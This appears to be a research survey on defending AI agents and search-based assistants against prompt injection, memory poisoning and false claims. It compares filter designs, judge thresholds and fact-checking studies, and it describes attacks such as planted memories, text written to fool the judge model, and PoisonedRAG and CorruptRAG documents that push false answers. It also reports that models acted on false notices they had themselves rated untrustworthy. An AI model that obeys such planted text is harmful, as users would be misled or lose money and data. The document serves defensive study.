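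A judge model's verdict can depend on the source of the content as well as its wording. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a judge that screens memories when an agent retrieves them. It considers whether each memory is relevant to the current question, whether it is safe to use, and how much the system trusts its source. It keeps a memory containing a directive if the source is trusted and discards it otherwise.

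To apply such a rule, the judge needs metadata from the surrounding software, such as who wrote the note and when. In *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026), the judge receives each memory's content, writer, date and context, and must classify the memory in one word as malicious or not.

A language model computes a probability for every token, or word fragment, that could come next. MemShield uses the probability of "yes" as the score, not just the judge's answer, so it can distinguish a judge that barely favours "yes" from one that is nearly certain. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such texts are hostile, whether the score is this probability or the confidence that MemForm's judge returns.

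### Rejecting a text or removing part of it

Some filters reject a whole text, while others remove only the suspect part. Rejection is safer when the text is a note the agent could do without. Rejection is a poor response to a long email the user has asked the agent to summarise, particularly if the filter flagged it by mistake.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks such as managing email and booking travel. Without any attack or filter, an agent running GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks. It completed 7% with a detector that stopped it whenever the detector suspected an injection, and 74% with CommandSans, which removes only the suspect words. The blocking detector stopped every attack in the main test. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced task completion less, from 73% to 62%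 when there was no attack.

Four filters, ranging from a small classifier to a large general-purpose model, illustrate the main designs. The table gives each model's size in parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

| Filter | Model | What it reads | What it does with a suspect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | DeBERTa-v3-base, 86 million parameters | The text | Labels the whole text an injection |
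| CommandSans | XLM-RoBERTa-base, 279 million | The text | Deletes words that instruct an AI |
| DataFilter | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 billion | The user's task and the text | Writes a cleaned copy |
| PromptArmor | A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4.1 | The text, with the user's task as possible context | Quotes the injected passage, which a program deletes |

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the classifier now called PIGuard. The classifier's original training set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Earlier classifiers had often learned to treat words such as "ignore" as proof of an attack. To measure this, Li and Liu assembled 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. Meta's PromptGuard classifier cleared fewer than 1% of them.

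To remove the shortcut from their own model, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier cleared 87% of the 339 test sentences, up from 64%, while its accuracy on real attacks barely changed, from 76% to 77%.

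CommandSans labels each token according to whether it belongs to an instruction for an AI system, and deletes those that do, whether the instruction is hostile or harmless. In one training example, an email asks John to post his application and also contains a line addressed to his email assistant. The correct labels mark only the line to the assistant. Because the classifier doesn't have to recognise hostility, Das and colleagues could train the basic version on 4,000 ordinary samples that contained no attacks, labelled by GPT-4. On AgentDojo, this version reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 35% to 6%. A version with additional training on synthetic attacks reduced it to 3%.

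*PARSE* (2026) suggests that such a filter might mistake the commanding language of legal and financial documents for instructions to an AI. This hypothesis is untested. Das and colleagues found no significant loss of usefulness in ordinary operation, but they didn't test legal or financial documents. Deleting instructions can also leave other harmful material behind. In a test with programming questions, CommandSans removed the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code.

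DataFilter reads the user's task along with the text to help it decide which instructions to keep. If the user asks about the week's to-do list, an email full of commands may be what the agent needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, built training examples from 19,000 pairs of tasks and texts. They inserted a task from one pair into the text of another and trained the model to reproduce the original text. They also included unaltered texts so the model would learn to leave harmless material alone.

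DataFilter writes out a new copy, so it can make mistakes that a program that only deletes words can't. Early versions sometimes invented an ending after removing an injection, or repeated the text endlessly. To discourage invented endings, Wang and colleagues added examples that broke off abruptly. They also added a special marker to show the model where to stop. With GPT-4o as the agent, the two strongest attacks they tried on AgentDojo each succeeded about 42% of the time without a filter and at most 0.2% with DataFilter. They didn't test attacks whose wording was optimised by automated search.

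PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model, with no special training, to check a text for an injection and extract any it finds. The model often changes the spacing or punctuation when it quotes a passage, so a program searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. The results depend heavily on the model. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11% of clean texts on AgentDojo and missed 16% of contaminated ones. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.6% and 0.1%.

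The deletion step can fail even when the model has detected the attack. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor for comparison, the model sometimes quoted the injection and also explained where it was, which made the search less reliable. They had to instruct the model to return only the passage.

These good results come mainly from attacks that contain a recognisable command. Dash and colleagues tested the four filters, without retraining them, on memory attacks, which also included invented facts. The filters caught between 23% and 68% of these attacks.

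### Setting the threshold

A program turns a judge's score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose a judge gives three notes scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter rejects the last two, and with a threshold of 0.9 it rejects only the last. Lowering the threshold can catch more hostile texts, but it can also reject more harmless ones.

Developers often choose a round number as the threshold. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for PromptGuard because its scores are usually below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the exact threshold makes little difference. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025), which gets its score from a second language model, defaults to 0.8. *PIGuard onnx*, a converted version of PIGuard, has a recommended threshold of 0.9 because the usual 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. These thresholds don't show which filter is strictest. Each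 model distributes its scores differently, so an operator who replaces the model has to choose the threshold again.

MemShield sets its threshold by measuring the judge's scores on clean text. It works when a question retrieves a batch of memories (four in the worked example). It targets coordinated poisoning, in which at least two memories in the batch are hostile and their metadata shows a common origin.

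Its first detector reads only the metadata. It computes the share of memory pairs written close together in time, the overlap between writers, and the share of memories from the most common context, such as a single session. In an example from Deshmukh and colleagues, a question about whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich retrieves four memories. One account wrote three of them within four seconds, in one session, and the fourth comes from a wiki. Three of the six pairs are close in time, so that share is 0.5. The four memories have two writers, so the overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four memories share a session, so the last share is 0.75.

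A formula with learned weights combines these values into a metadata score of 0.91. The threshold is 0.78, the 95th percentile for clean batches, so MemShield flags this batch without calling the judge. When the metadata score is below the threshold, the judge scores each memory separately. MemShield flags the batch if the highest of these scores, M, is above a second threshold, τ, and otherwise passes all the memories to the agent.

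### How clean text limits false alarms

Deshmukh and colleagues choose τ by split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of known examples to limit the error rate on new ones. The operator collects N clean batches, runs the judge on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an intended false alarm rate α, a simple choice for τ is the score at position j = ⌈N(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

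Now a new clean batch arrives. The argument assumes that it is exchangeable with the calibration batches, which means that shuffling all N + 1 batches wouldn't change the probability of any result. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the combined ranking. A false alarm requires a score above τ, so the new batch must rank above at least j of the others. Only N + 1 − j positions satisfy that condition, and ties can only make a false alarm less likely. Because j is at least N(1 − α), it follows that:

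Pr(false alarm) ≤ (N + 1 − j)/(N + 1) ≤ (1 + Nα)/(N + 1) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

For α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, so the judge should flag at most about 8.2% of clean batches on average. With 200 calibration batches, the bound falls to about 5.5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a slightly stricter rule that uses position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. With 30 batches, this rule sets τ at the highest clean score.

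Exchangeability is hard to satisfy when an agent's work changes. If the operator calibrates the judge on English office notes and the agent later saves German medical records, the records may score higher even though nothing is wrong with them. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the general requirement that calibration scores must represent those encountered in deployment.

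The bound also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With only 30 batches, an operator could by chance get a threshold that flags 2% of clean batches, or one that flags 12%. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend recalibrating with at least 200 batches.

The bound limits false alarms on clean text but not missed attacks. Mistral-7B, one of the four judge models tested, gave clean memories such high scores that calibration raised the threshold τ to 1.0. No probability can exceed 1, so this judge never raised a false alarm and never caught an attack. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, caught 31% of attacks on its own.

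Adding the metadata detector raised the average share of attacks caught from 38% to 99%. The detector also reached 99% without the judge, so the judge contributed little in these tests. This is unsurprising because the attacks left the traces that the detector looks for. When the attacker disguised the writers, times and contexts together, MemShield caught 47%. A single hostile memory is outside MemShield's scope.

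The complete filter also raised more false alarms than the judge's bound might suggest. In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the results as within the 0.082 bound, but the presentation reports an average of 0.096. This is probably because the bound applies only to the judge. The metadata detector has a separate threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, and its false alarms add to the judge's.

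MemShield made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a filter that judges every memory, but almost all of this saving came from the test data, in which two thirds of the batches were poisoned. The judge examines every batch that the metadata detector doesn't flag, including nearly all the clean ones. In ordinary use, where most batches are clean, it would run on nearly every request.

### Text written for the judge

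A judge has to read the text it is judging, so whoever wrote that text can address the judge directly. Das and colleagues showed this with GPT-4, using the same instructions they had given it to label their training data. They gave it an email with one passage meant for the agent and another meant for the filter. GPT-4 returned the email without marking the harmful instruction.

This is why CommandSans uses a small model that can label instructions but can't follow them. In a trial with human attackers, some still got past it by breaking up words, and one of 360 submissions succeeded by presenting its demand as a compliance rule. MemShield's metadata detector doesn't read the content, so the content's wording can't fool it, but it also can't detect a suspicious sentence.

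DataSentinel, a detector that Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested, uses the weakness. Its developers trained a model to be easily distracted by injected instructions. The filter asks this model to repeat a code, then shows it the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the code, the filter flags the text as containing an injected instruction. In Shi and colleagues' test, DataSentinel rarely raised a false alarm but missed 49% of contaminated texts.

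Shi and colleagues argue that a model can be a good judge even if it is vulnerable as an agent. Attacks on an unprotected GPT-4.1 agent succeeded 55% of the time, yet the same model missed almost none when used as a filter. Telling a model to look for instructions evidently makes it less likely to obey them. But those attacks targeted the agent, and an attacker who expects a judge can target it too. Software can put markers around the untrusted text to separate it from the judge's instructions, but the same model still has to interpret both. When Shi and colleagues used such markers to protect the agent, the attack success rate fell only from 55% to 52%.

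## Can a judge model tell a true claim from a false one?

A judge model that catches nearly every hidden instruction can still let through a false comment that a camera is waterproof to 30 metres. Rejecting the comment requires evidence about the camera. The judge can draw on what it learned in training, the commenter's reputation, and what other sources say about the camera's waterproofing.

Each of these signals fails in predictable circumstances. If the camera came out after the model's training ended, the model has learned nothing about it. Reputation helps little when the source is unknown or when a forger uses a trusted name. Several sources may agree because they copied the same mistake, or because one person posted it several times. In tests, models judge claims poorly from memory and much better when given good evidence, so most of the difficulty is in finding that evidence.

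### What the model learned in training

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Working from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned ratings and gives all six ratings equal weight. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Choosing among six ratings is harder than choosing between true and false, a task on which GPT-3 reached almost 70% accuracy in a 2023 study that the paper cites. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before.

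A judge model's memory is weakest on recent events. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test with 800 false claims, written by AI, about eight events that a model reported not knowing. The model gave a verdict on each claim and its basis for that verdict. It reported no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims about four subjects, including the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge. For the World Economic Forum's 2024 meeting, the figure was only 17%, because conspiracy stories about the forum had circulated for years. These figures rely on the model's own reports, but they suggest that a model can reject some new falsehoods because they resemble old ones. Resemblance wouldn't help it catch a wrong depth limit for a new camera, because the error would look like thousands of correct specifications.

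### Learn2Discern

A judge often has to weigh its own knowledge against a source that contradicts it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues built the Learn2Discern benchmark to measure how models handle such conflicts (*Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, 2026). Its 4,248 questions have numerical answers and come from trivia, common knowledge, real search queries, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

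In each trial, the model answers a question. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gives a particular answer, and ask it to answer again. They produce the site's supposed answer by multiplying the true one by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites are real, and half are reliable and half unreliable according to a score that combines several existing ratings. Each half is split equally among three levels of popularity. The researchers vary the site's reliability and the claim's accuracy independently to measure the effect of each.

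*Source discernment* is the rank correlation ρ(Δ, S) between the size of the change in the model's answer, Δ = |P₁ − P₂|, and the site's reliability score S, where P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ its second. A value of 1 means the model always changes its answer more for a more reliable site, 0 means reliability makes no difference, and −1 means the model always changes its answer less for a more reliable site.

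*Truth discernment* measures whether the model changes its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was. For a true value T and a claim C, Ashkinaze and colleagues define the improvement as

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Suppose the true value is 60, the model first answers 50, and the site's claim is 120. The improvement from adopting the claim is I = |50 − 60| − |120 − 60| = 10 − 60 = −50. The model's error would rise from 10 to 60, so the model should barely move. If the claim had been 60, the improvement would have been 10 − 0 = 10, and the model should have moved further. Truth discernment is the rank correlation ρ(Δ, I) over many such trials. The measure is slightly crude because it treats the claim of 120 as harmful even if the model moves only from 50 to 60, the true value.

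Almost all the results were close to chance. The table lists seven of the 13 models. Its last column is the share of correct first answers that each model kept when a site contradicted them.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
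| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Between trials with the same question and the same distortion, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

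Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment and kept more of their correct answers, but their source discernment wasn't consistently better. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22 while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on all three measures. Source discernment may not have improved along with truth discernment because better reasoning helps a model notice when a number doesn't fit what it knows, while judging a site requires specific knowledge about that site. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the newest model tested, so truth discernment may have improved further since.

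Models used outside claims best on the question sets where their first answers were already the most accurate. They were also far more accurate about OECD countries, which are mostly rich, than about other countries. A judge that relies on memory will therefore tend to be weakest on the subjects where a system needs to search.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried four longer prompts. Asking models to rate the site's reliability before answering improved source discernment to 0.09. Asking them to consider whether their first answer had been correct helped them keep correct answers, and asking them to reason step by step improved two of the truth-related measures. Asking them to weigh their first answer against the strength of the new evidence improved source discernment, but it made them change their answers too readily and give up more correct ones.

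The reliability ratings help explain why source discernment is so low. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert-based scores, so they are partly accurate but misjudge many sites. The models' changes of answer had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also apply their judgments inconsistently.

Source discernment remained near zero when the researchers repeated part of the experiment on two small models, telling the models that they had found the claim in their own web search. The researchers ran this test because the models may have been right to ignore the site's name when they had only the user's word for what the site had published. A stronger reservation is that Learn2Discern measures how a model revises its own answer, while a filter's judge only has to rate a text or its source. The correlation of 0.41 is a better guide to that task.

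### Ratings of websites

Other studies have found similar agreement between models and experts. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated news sites from their names. Their ratings correlated at about 0.50 with experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another. Because the models agree with each other more than with the experts, they probably share many of their errors, and polling several of them would add less than it seems to. The larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known sites, which is sensible but leaves a filter with no rating for those sites.

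Famous outlets are easier for a model to judge. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a model's ratings of eight news brands and those of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites. With only eight brands, the confidence interval is wide, running from 0.26 to 1.

A judge model can assess a new site that has no reputation yet by reading its articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that rates a site's credibility as low, medium or high without being given its name. For each article, the system searches Google for evidence and asks Meta's Llama 3.3 whether the article is true, mixed or false. The model also checks for propaganda, political bias and headlines that misrepresent the text. Recent articles count for more: an article's weight is 1/(yᵣ − yᵢ + 1), where yᵣ is the year of the site's latest article and yᵢ is the year of this one, so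 an article from the previous year counts half as much as one from the latest year. A decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, turns the weighted results into a rating.

The researchers tested the system on 60 sites, using articles published after the release of Llama 3.3. Half of the sites were also new. The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating for 92% of the sites. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, matched 56% when it rated the same sites from its training alone. This is strong evidence that a judge model can rate unfamiliar sources if it checks what they publish.

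However, the system needs enough articles from a site to rate it reliably. In a broader test, it never misclassified a site with eight or more articles. But it rated Fox News as highly credible after seeing one accurate article, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet's credibility as low. An attacker could probably exploit this by publishing accurate articles for a while before adding a false one.

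Imitation is a separate problem. If a judge reads "DeBank" on the copied page that Zscaler found, it may give the page the real company's reputation. The surrounding software can prevent this by looking up the rating for the page's actual web address or the holder of a verified signature, instead of relying on the name in the text.

A judge model can also identify what kind of source a page is, which seems to be easier than judging how reliable it is. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini sort cited pages into types such as official institution, research paper, company and blog, then looked up each type's suitability for the subject in a table they had validated with specialists. Across this and their other classification tasks, the model's agreement with human annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is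 the level expected by chance.

Seo and colleagues applied this method to 761,495 citations by ten models with web search. About 27% were to unsuitable types of source, such as a personal blog cited to answer a medical question. These models' search tools evidently don't screen sources strictly. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries and found that the AI engines' sources were no more credible.

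### Official-sounding names and repeated claims

When two sources disagree about a subject that the model's training didn't cover, the model can compare the sources or count how often each version appears. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied both methods in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

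Every person, place and product in the experiment was fictional, so the model couldn't answer from memory. It saw two tables about the same person or thing that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose one. The researchers first recorded the probability of each choice with no sources named. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. If a model gave version A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A came from a government agency and B from a newspaper, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points. They also swapped the order of the tables, because models often favour a particular position.

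All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also did better, which fits the influence of popularity in Learn2Discern.

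This ranking is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the institutions didn't exist. An official-sounding name was enough to shift the answer, which suggests an attacker could benefit from inventing a civil registry instead of copying a real one. Schuster and colleagues didn't test imitations of real institutions.

The ranking reversed when the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once. All the models then favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no information. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when the researchers showed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people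 who supported it.

This is a serious weakness because it is easy to post the same claim on several pages. It also affects systems that take a majority vote across retrieved passages, since a vote is informative only if the passages are independent. Removing duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but on the web, copies are often reworded, and two pages with the same claim may be separate confirmations.

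Nothing in the tables favoured either version, so the right response for a judge would have been to decline to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

An instruction to consider the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training penalised the student when its answer to either prompt departed from the teacher's answer to the prompt without the repetition. This taught the student to answer as if it had seen each table once.

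Schuster and colleagues trained the student model on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. When one table came from the government and the other had no source, the training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government's table. When one table came from the government and the other from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These are good results, but they come from one small model choosing between two tidy tables, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works on realistic documents.

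### Credible text and true text

Many judge prompts test for credibility, which isn't the same as truth. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found how much the two can differ while building a set of misleading stories for *Beyond Belief*. Four models wrote 10,794 short texts about recent events, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, accepted 8,201 of them as credible and likely to be shared. Two people then checked 150 of the accepted texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none that they could show to be false. A developer who assumed these stories were false and used them to test a detector would not have measured how well it detects false claims.

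The judge also accepted false texts. Kanaan and colleagues generated a second set of notices that asked the reader to act on false information. The judge accepted between 77% and 88% of notices about logistics, such as a changed schedule or location, but none of 400 notices about consumer finance, which looked more like familiar scams. It accepted 90% of texts written as news reports and 45% of texts on the same topics and events written as instructions to the reader.

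Models did better on misinformation that was already in circulation. Three of them rated 466 credible news items and 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false on a scale from 1 to 7. The news items averaged between 4.8 and 5.7, and the false claims between 2.7 and 3.6. Removing quotations and the names of American politicians from the claims barely changed the gap. The claims and news items still differed in format and source, which may partly explain the gap.

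A model may still act on a notice it has given a low rating. Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate 196 false notices, then asked them to do what each notice requested, using simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most cautious, refused every false request for payments or login details but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it had rated them 1.7 on average. The models acted partly because the user directly asked them to. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did correct actions on genuine notices.

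Asking for a rating itself reduced harmful actions, which rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left that step out. A general warning about false information also reduced them in four of the five models. For Gemini, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. Training two smaller models on false and genuine notices worked better on real scams and false claims, though much of the benefit disappeared without the rating step. For a filter, these results favour enforcing the judge's rating in code, because a program that withholds every text rated below 4 doesn't rely on the agent to act on a low rating.

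### Checking a claim against evidence

An automated claim checker looks for documents about a claim and decides whether they support it. Many checkers do only the second step, using a document they are given. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes one that matches the best published checkers on a public benchmark of this task. Such a tool is useful for catching an assistant that misreports its sources, but it wouldn't catch the false comment about the camera, because the comment does support the answer "30 metres".

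Models can be very accurate when given the right evidence. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 0.89. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three 96% of the time, so the models mainly had to recognise the claim and report a journalist's verdict. This would be useful for filtering recurring falsehoods, but it doesn't show that models can judge a new claim.

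Ordinary web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, partly because the model often found PolitiFact's article on the claim it was judging. It linked to that article in 46% of its answers. But two Gemini models did worse with search than comparable models without it, and they almost never cited a page.

Other comparisons also point to retrieval as the main obstacle. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on four sets of claims about science, climate and general topics. Replacing the evidence the systems found with evidence chosen by people improved accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On one set of climate claims, some models that saw only the claim beat more sophisticated systems that also read retrieved evidence, so poor evidence can be worse than none. Success on one subject didn't carry over to others. The system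 that did best on a set of scientific claims scored 0.70 on those and 0.31 on the climate claims. An operator therefore needs to test a checker on the kind of text it will screen.

Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, is one of the most visible claim checkers in public use. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of posts. In a new comparison, the AI search engine Perplexity confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve. The two comparisons used different posts and categories, which may explain the higher figures, but Grok and Perplexity may also make some of the same mistakes.

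Experts often disagree about whether a claim is true, which limits how well any judge can score. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, experts' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether there was enough evidence to write that "most states" hold a certain view. AI judges agreed moderately with the experts. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. The fact-checker found that the judge was right or the claim was open to dispute in 60% of them, so some of the errors counted against a judge are errors in the experts' labels.

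Test scores can also be too high, because most tests use old claims. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) identifies two ways later information leaks into a test. The model may have learned the outcome during training, and a search may return articles written after the claim. A filter that checks a claim on the day it appears has neither advantage. If false claims usually spread before anyone publishes good evidence against them, even a perfect checker would not find that evidence in time. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

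## How well can poisoned pages be kept out of search-based answers?

Judge models check claims far better when they have good evidence, but a search-based assistant gathers its evidence from pages that strangers can write. An attacker only has to get a false page among the handful that the system retrieves for a question. In tests from 2024, attackers who did this usually got the system to give the answer they wanted. Newer filters stop most of these attacks, but do worse against attackers who know how the filter works.

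### Similar to the question, true or not

A retriever's encoder turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts on the same subject. The retriever then ranks documents by how closely their lists match the question's.

Suppose each list has two numbers instead of several hundred, and a question about how deep a camera can go becomes (0.8, 0.6). The manual, which gives the true limit of 10 metres, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A forum post that gives 30 metres, worded much like the question, becomes (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the manual a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the post a score of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the post ranks first. Correcting the post's 30 metres to 10 would barely change its score, because it would still be about the same subject.

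The retriever's score doesn't show whether a document contains an answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted control documents that contained only the question. The retriever returned them every time, but they produced the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 6% of cases.

### Five planted texts among millions

Researchers have tested most later defences against an attack called PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add a few texts to the collection that the system searches. They can't read the collection, or query or inspect the language model that writes the answers. In the black-box version they also know nothing about the retriever, while in the white-box version they have its parameters, as they would if the operator used a publicly available one. To succeed, a planted text has to rank among the retrieved documents and then lead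 the model to give the false answer.

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three standard sets and planted five texts for each question. The collections held 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from more than one page, and 8.8 million for MS MARCO. The system retrieved five texts per question. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, the success rate was at least 88%.

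An operator who spot-checked the system would probably have missed the attack. Of 1,000 questions the attacker hadn't targeted, 0.3% retrieved a planted text and none got a changed answer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and the design favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model usually received only planted texts.

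Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They checked 50 ordinary questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would outnumber those. They therefore limited the attacker to one text per question, which cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG to between 52% and 69% on Natural Questions.

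Their own attack, CorruptRAG, did much better with one text. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across the three sets and four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. The planted text asserts a wrong answer and casts doubt on the right one. The attacker therefore has to know the right answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference, which suggests that one persuasive page can outweigh many genuine ones when the model reads them together.

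### Why the first filters failed

The earliest filters looked for odd writing. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text R with |R| words, the score is

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. Random strings score high and ordinary prose scores low. But GPT-4 had written PoisonedRAG's texts, and they read like ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues found that any cut-off strict enough to catch most of them also rejected a large share of clean texts.

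Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tried to make the idea work by scoring each half of a text separately. A planted text often joins a part written for the retriever to a part written for the model, and the halves may differ in fluency. Their filter flags a text if the gap between its halves is unusual for the collection, if either half scores very high, or if the whole text is unusually similar to the question. The cut-off for similarity is hard to set, because the system retrieves texts for their similarity to the question. A cut-off based on randomly chosen texts, as the paper describes, would probably reject many good matches too.

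Another defence has a language model reword the question before the search, in the hope that texts tailored to the original wording will no longer match the question. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The reduction was small because an encoder turns two wordings of the same question into similar lists of numbers. CorruptRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions.

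Zou and colleagues hashed every text and deleted duplicates, but this did not change any of the three rates. The planted texts made the same claim in different words, so no two had the same hash.

Retrieving more documents helped more. When the model read 50 documents per question instead of five, about a tenth of them were planted, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The success rate rose again when the attacker planted more documents. The defense also gave the model ten times as much to read. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version of this defense that expands the correct material. It cut the success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%.

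A judge model built to detect injected instructions caught 95% of planted texts that contained an instruction. Against the CorruptRAG attack, whose texts contain no explicit instruction, it caught 10% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones, so a flag was no evidence of poisoning.

### Taking one passage away

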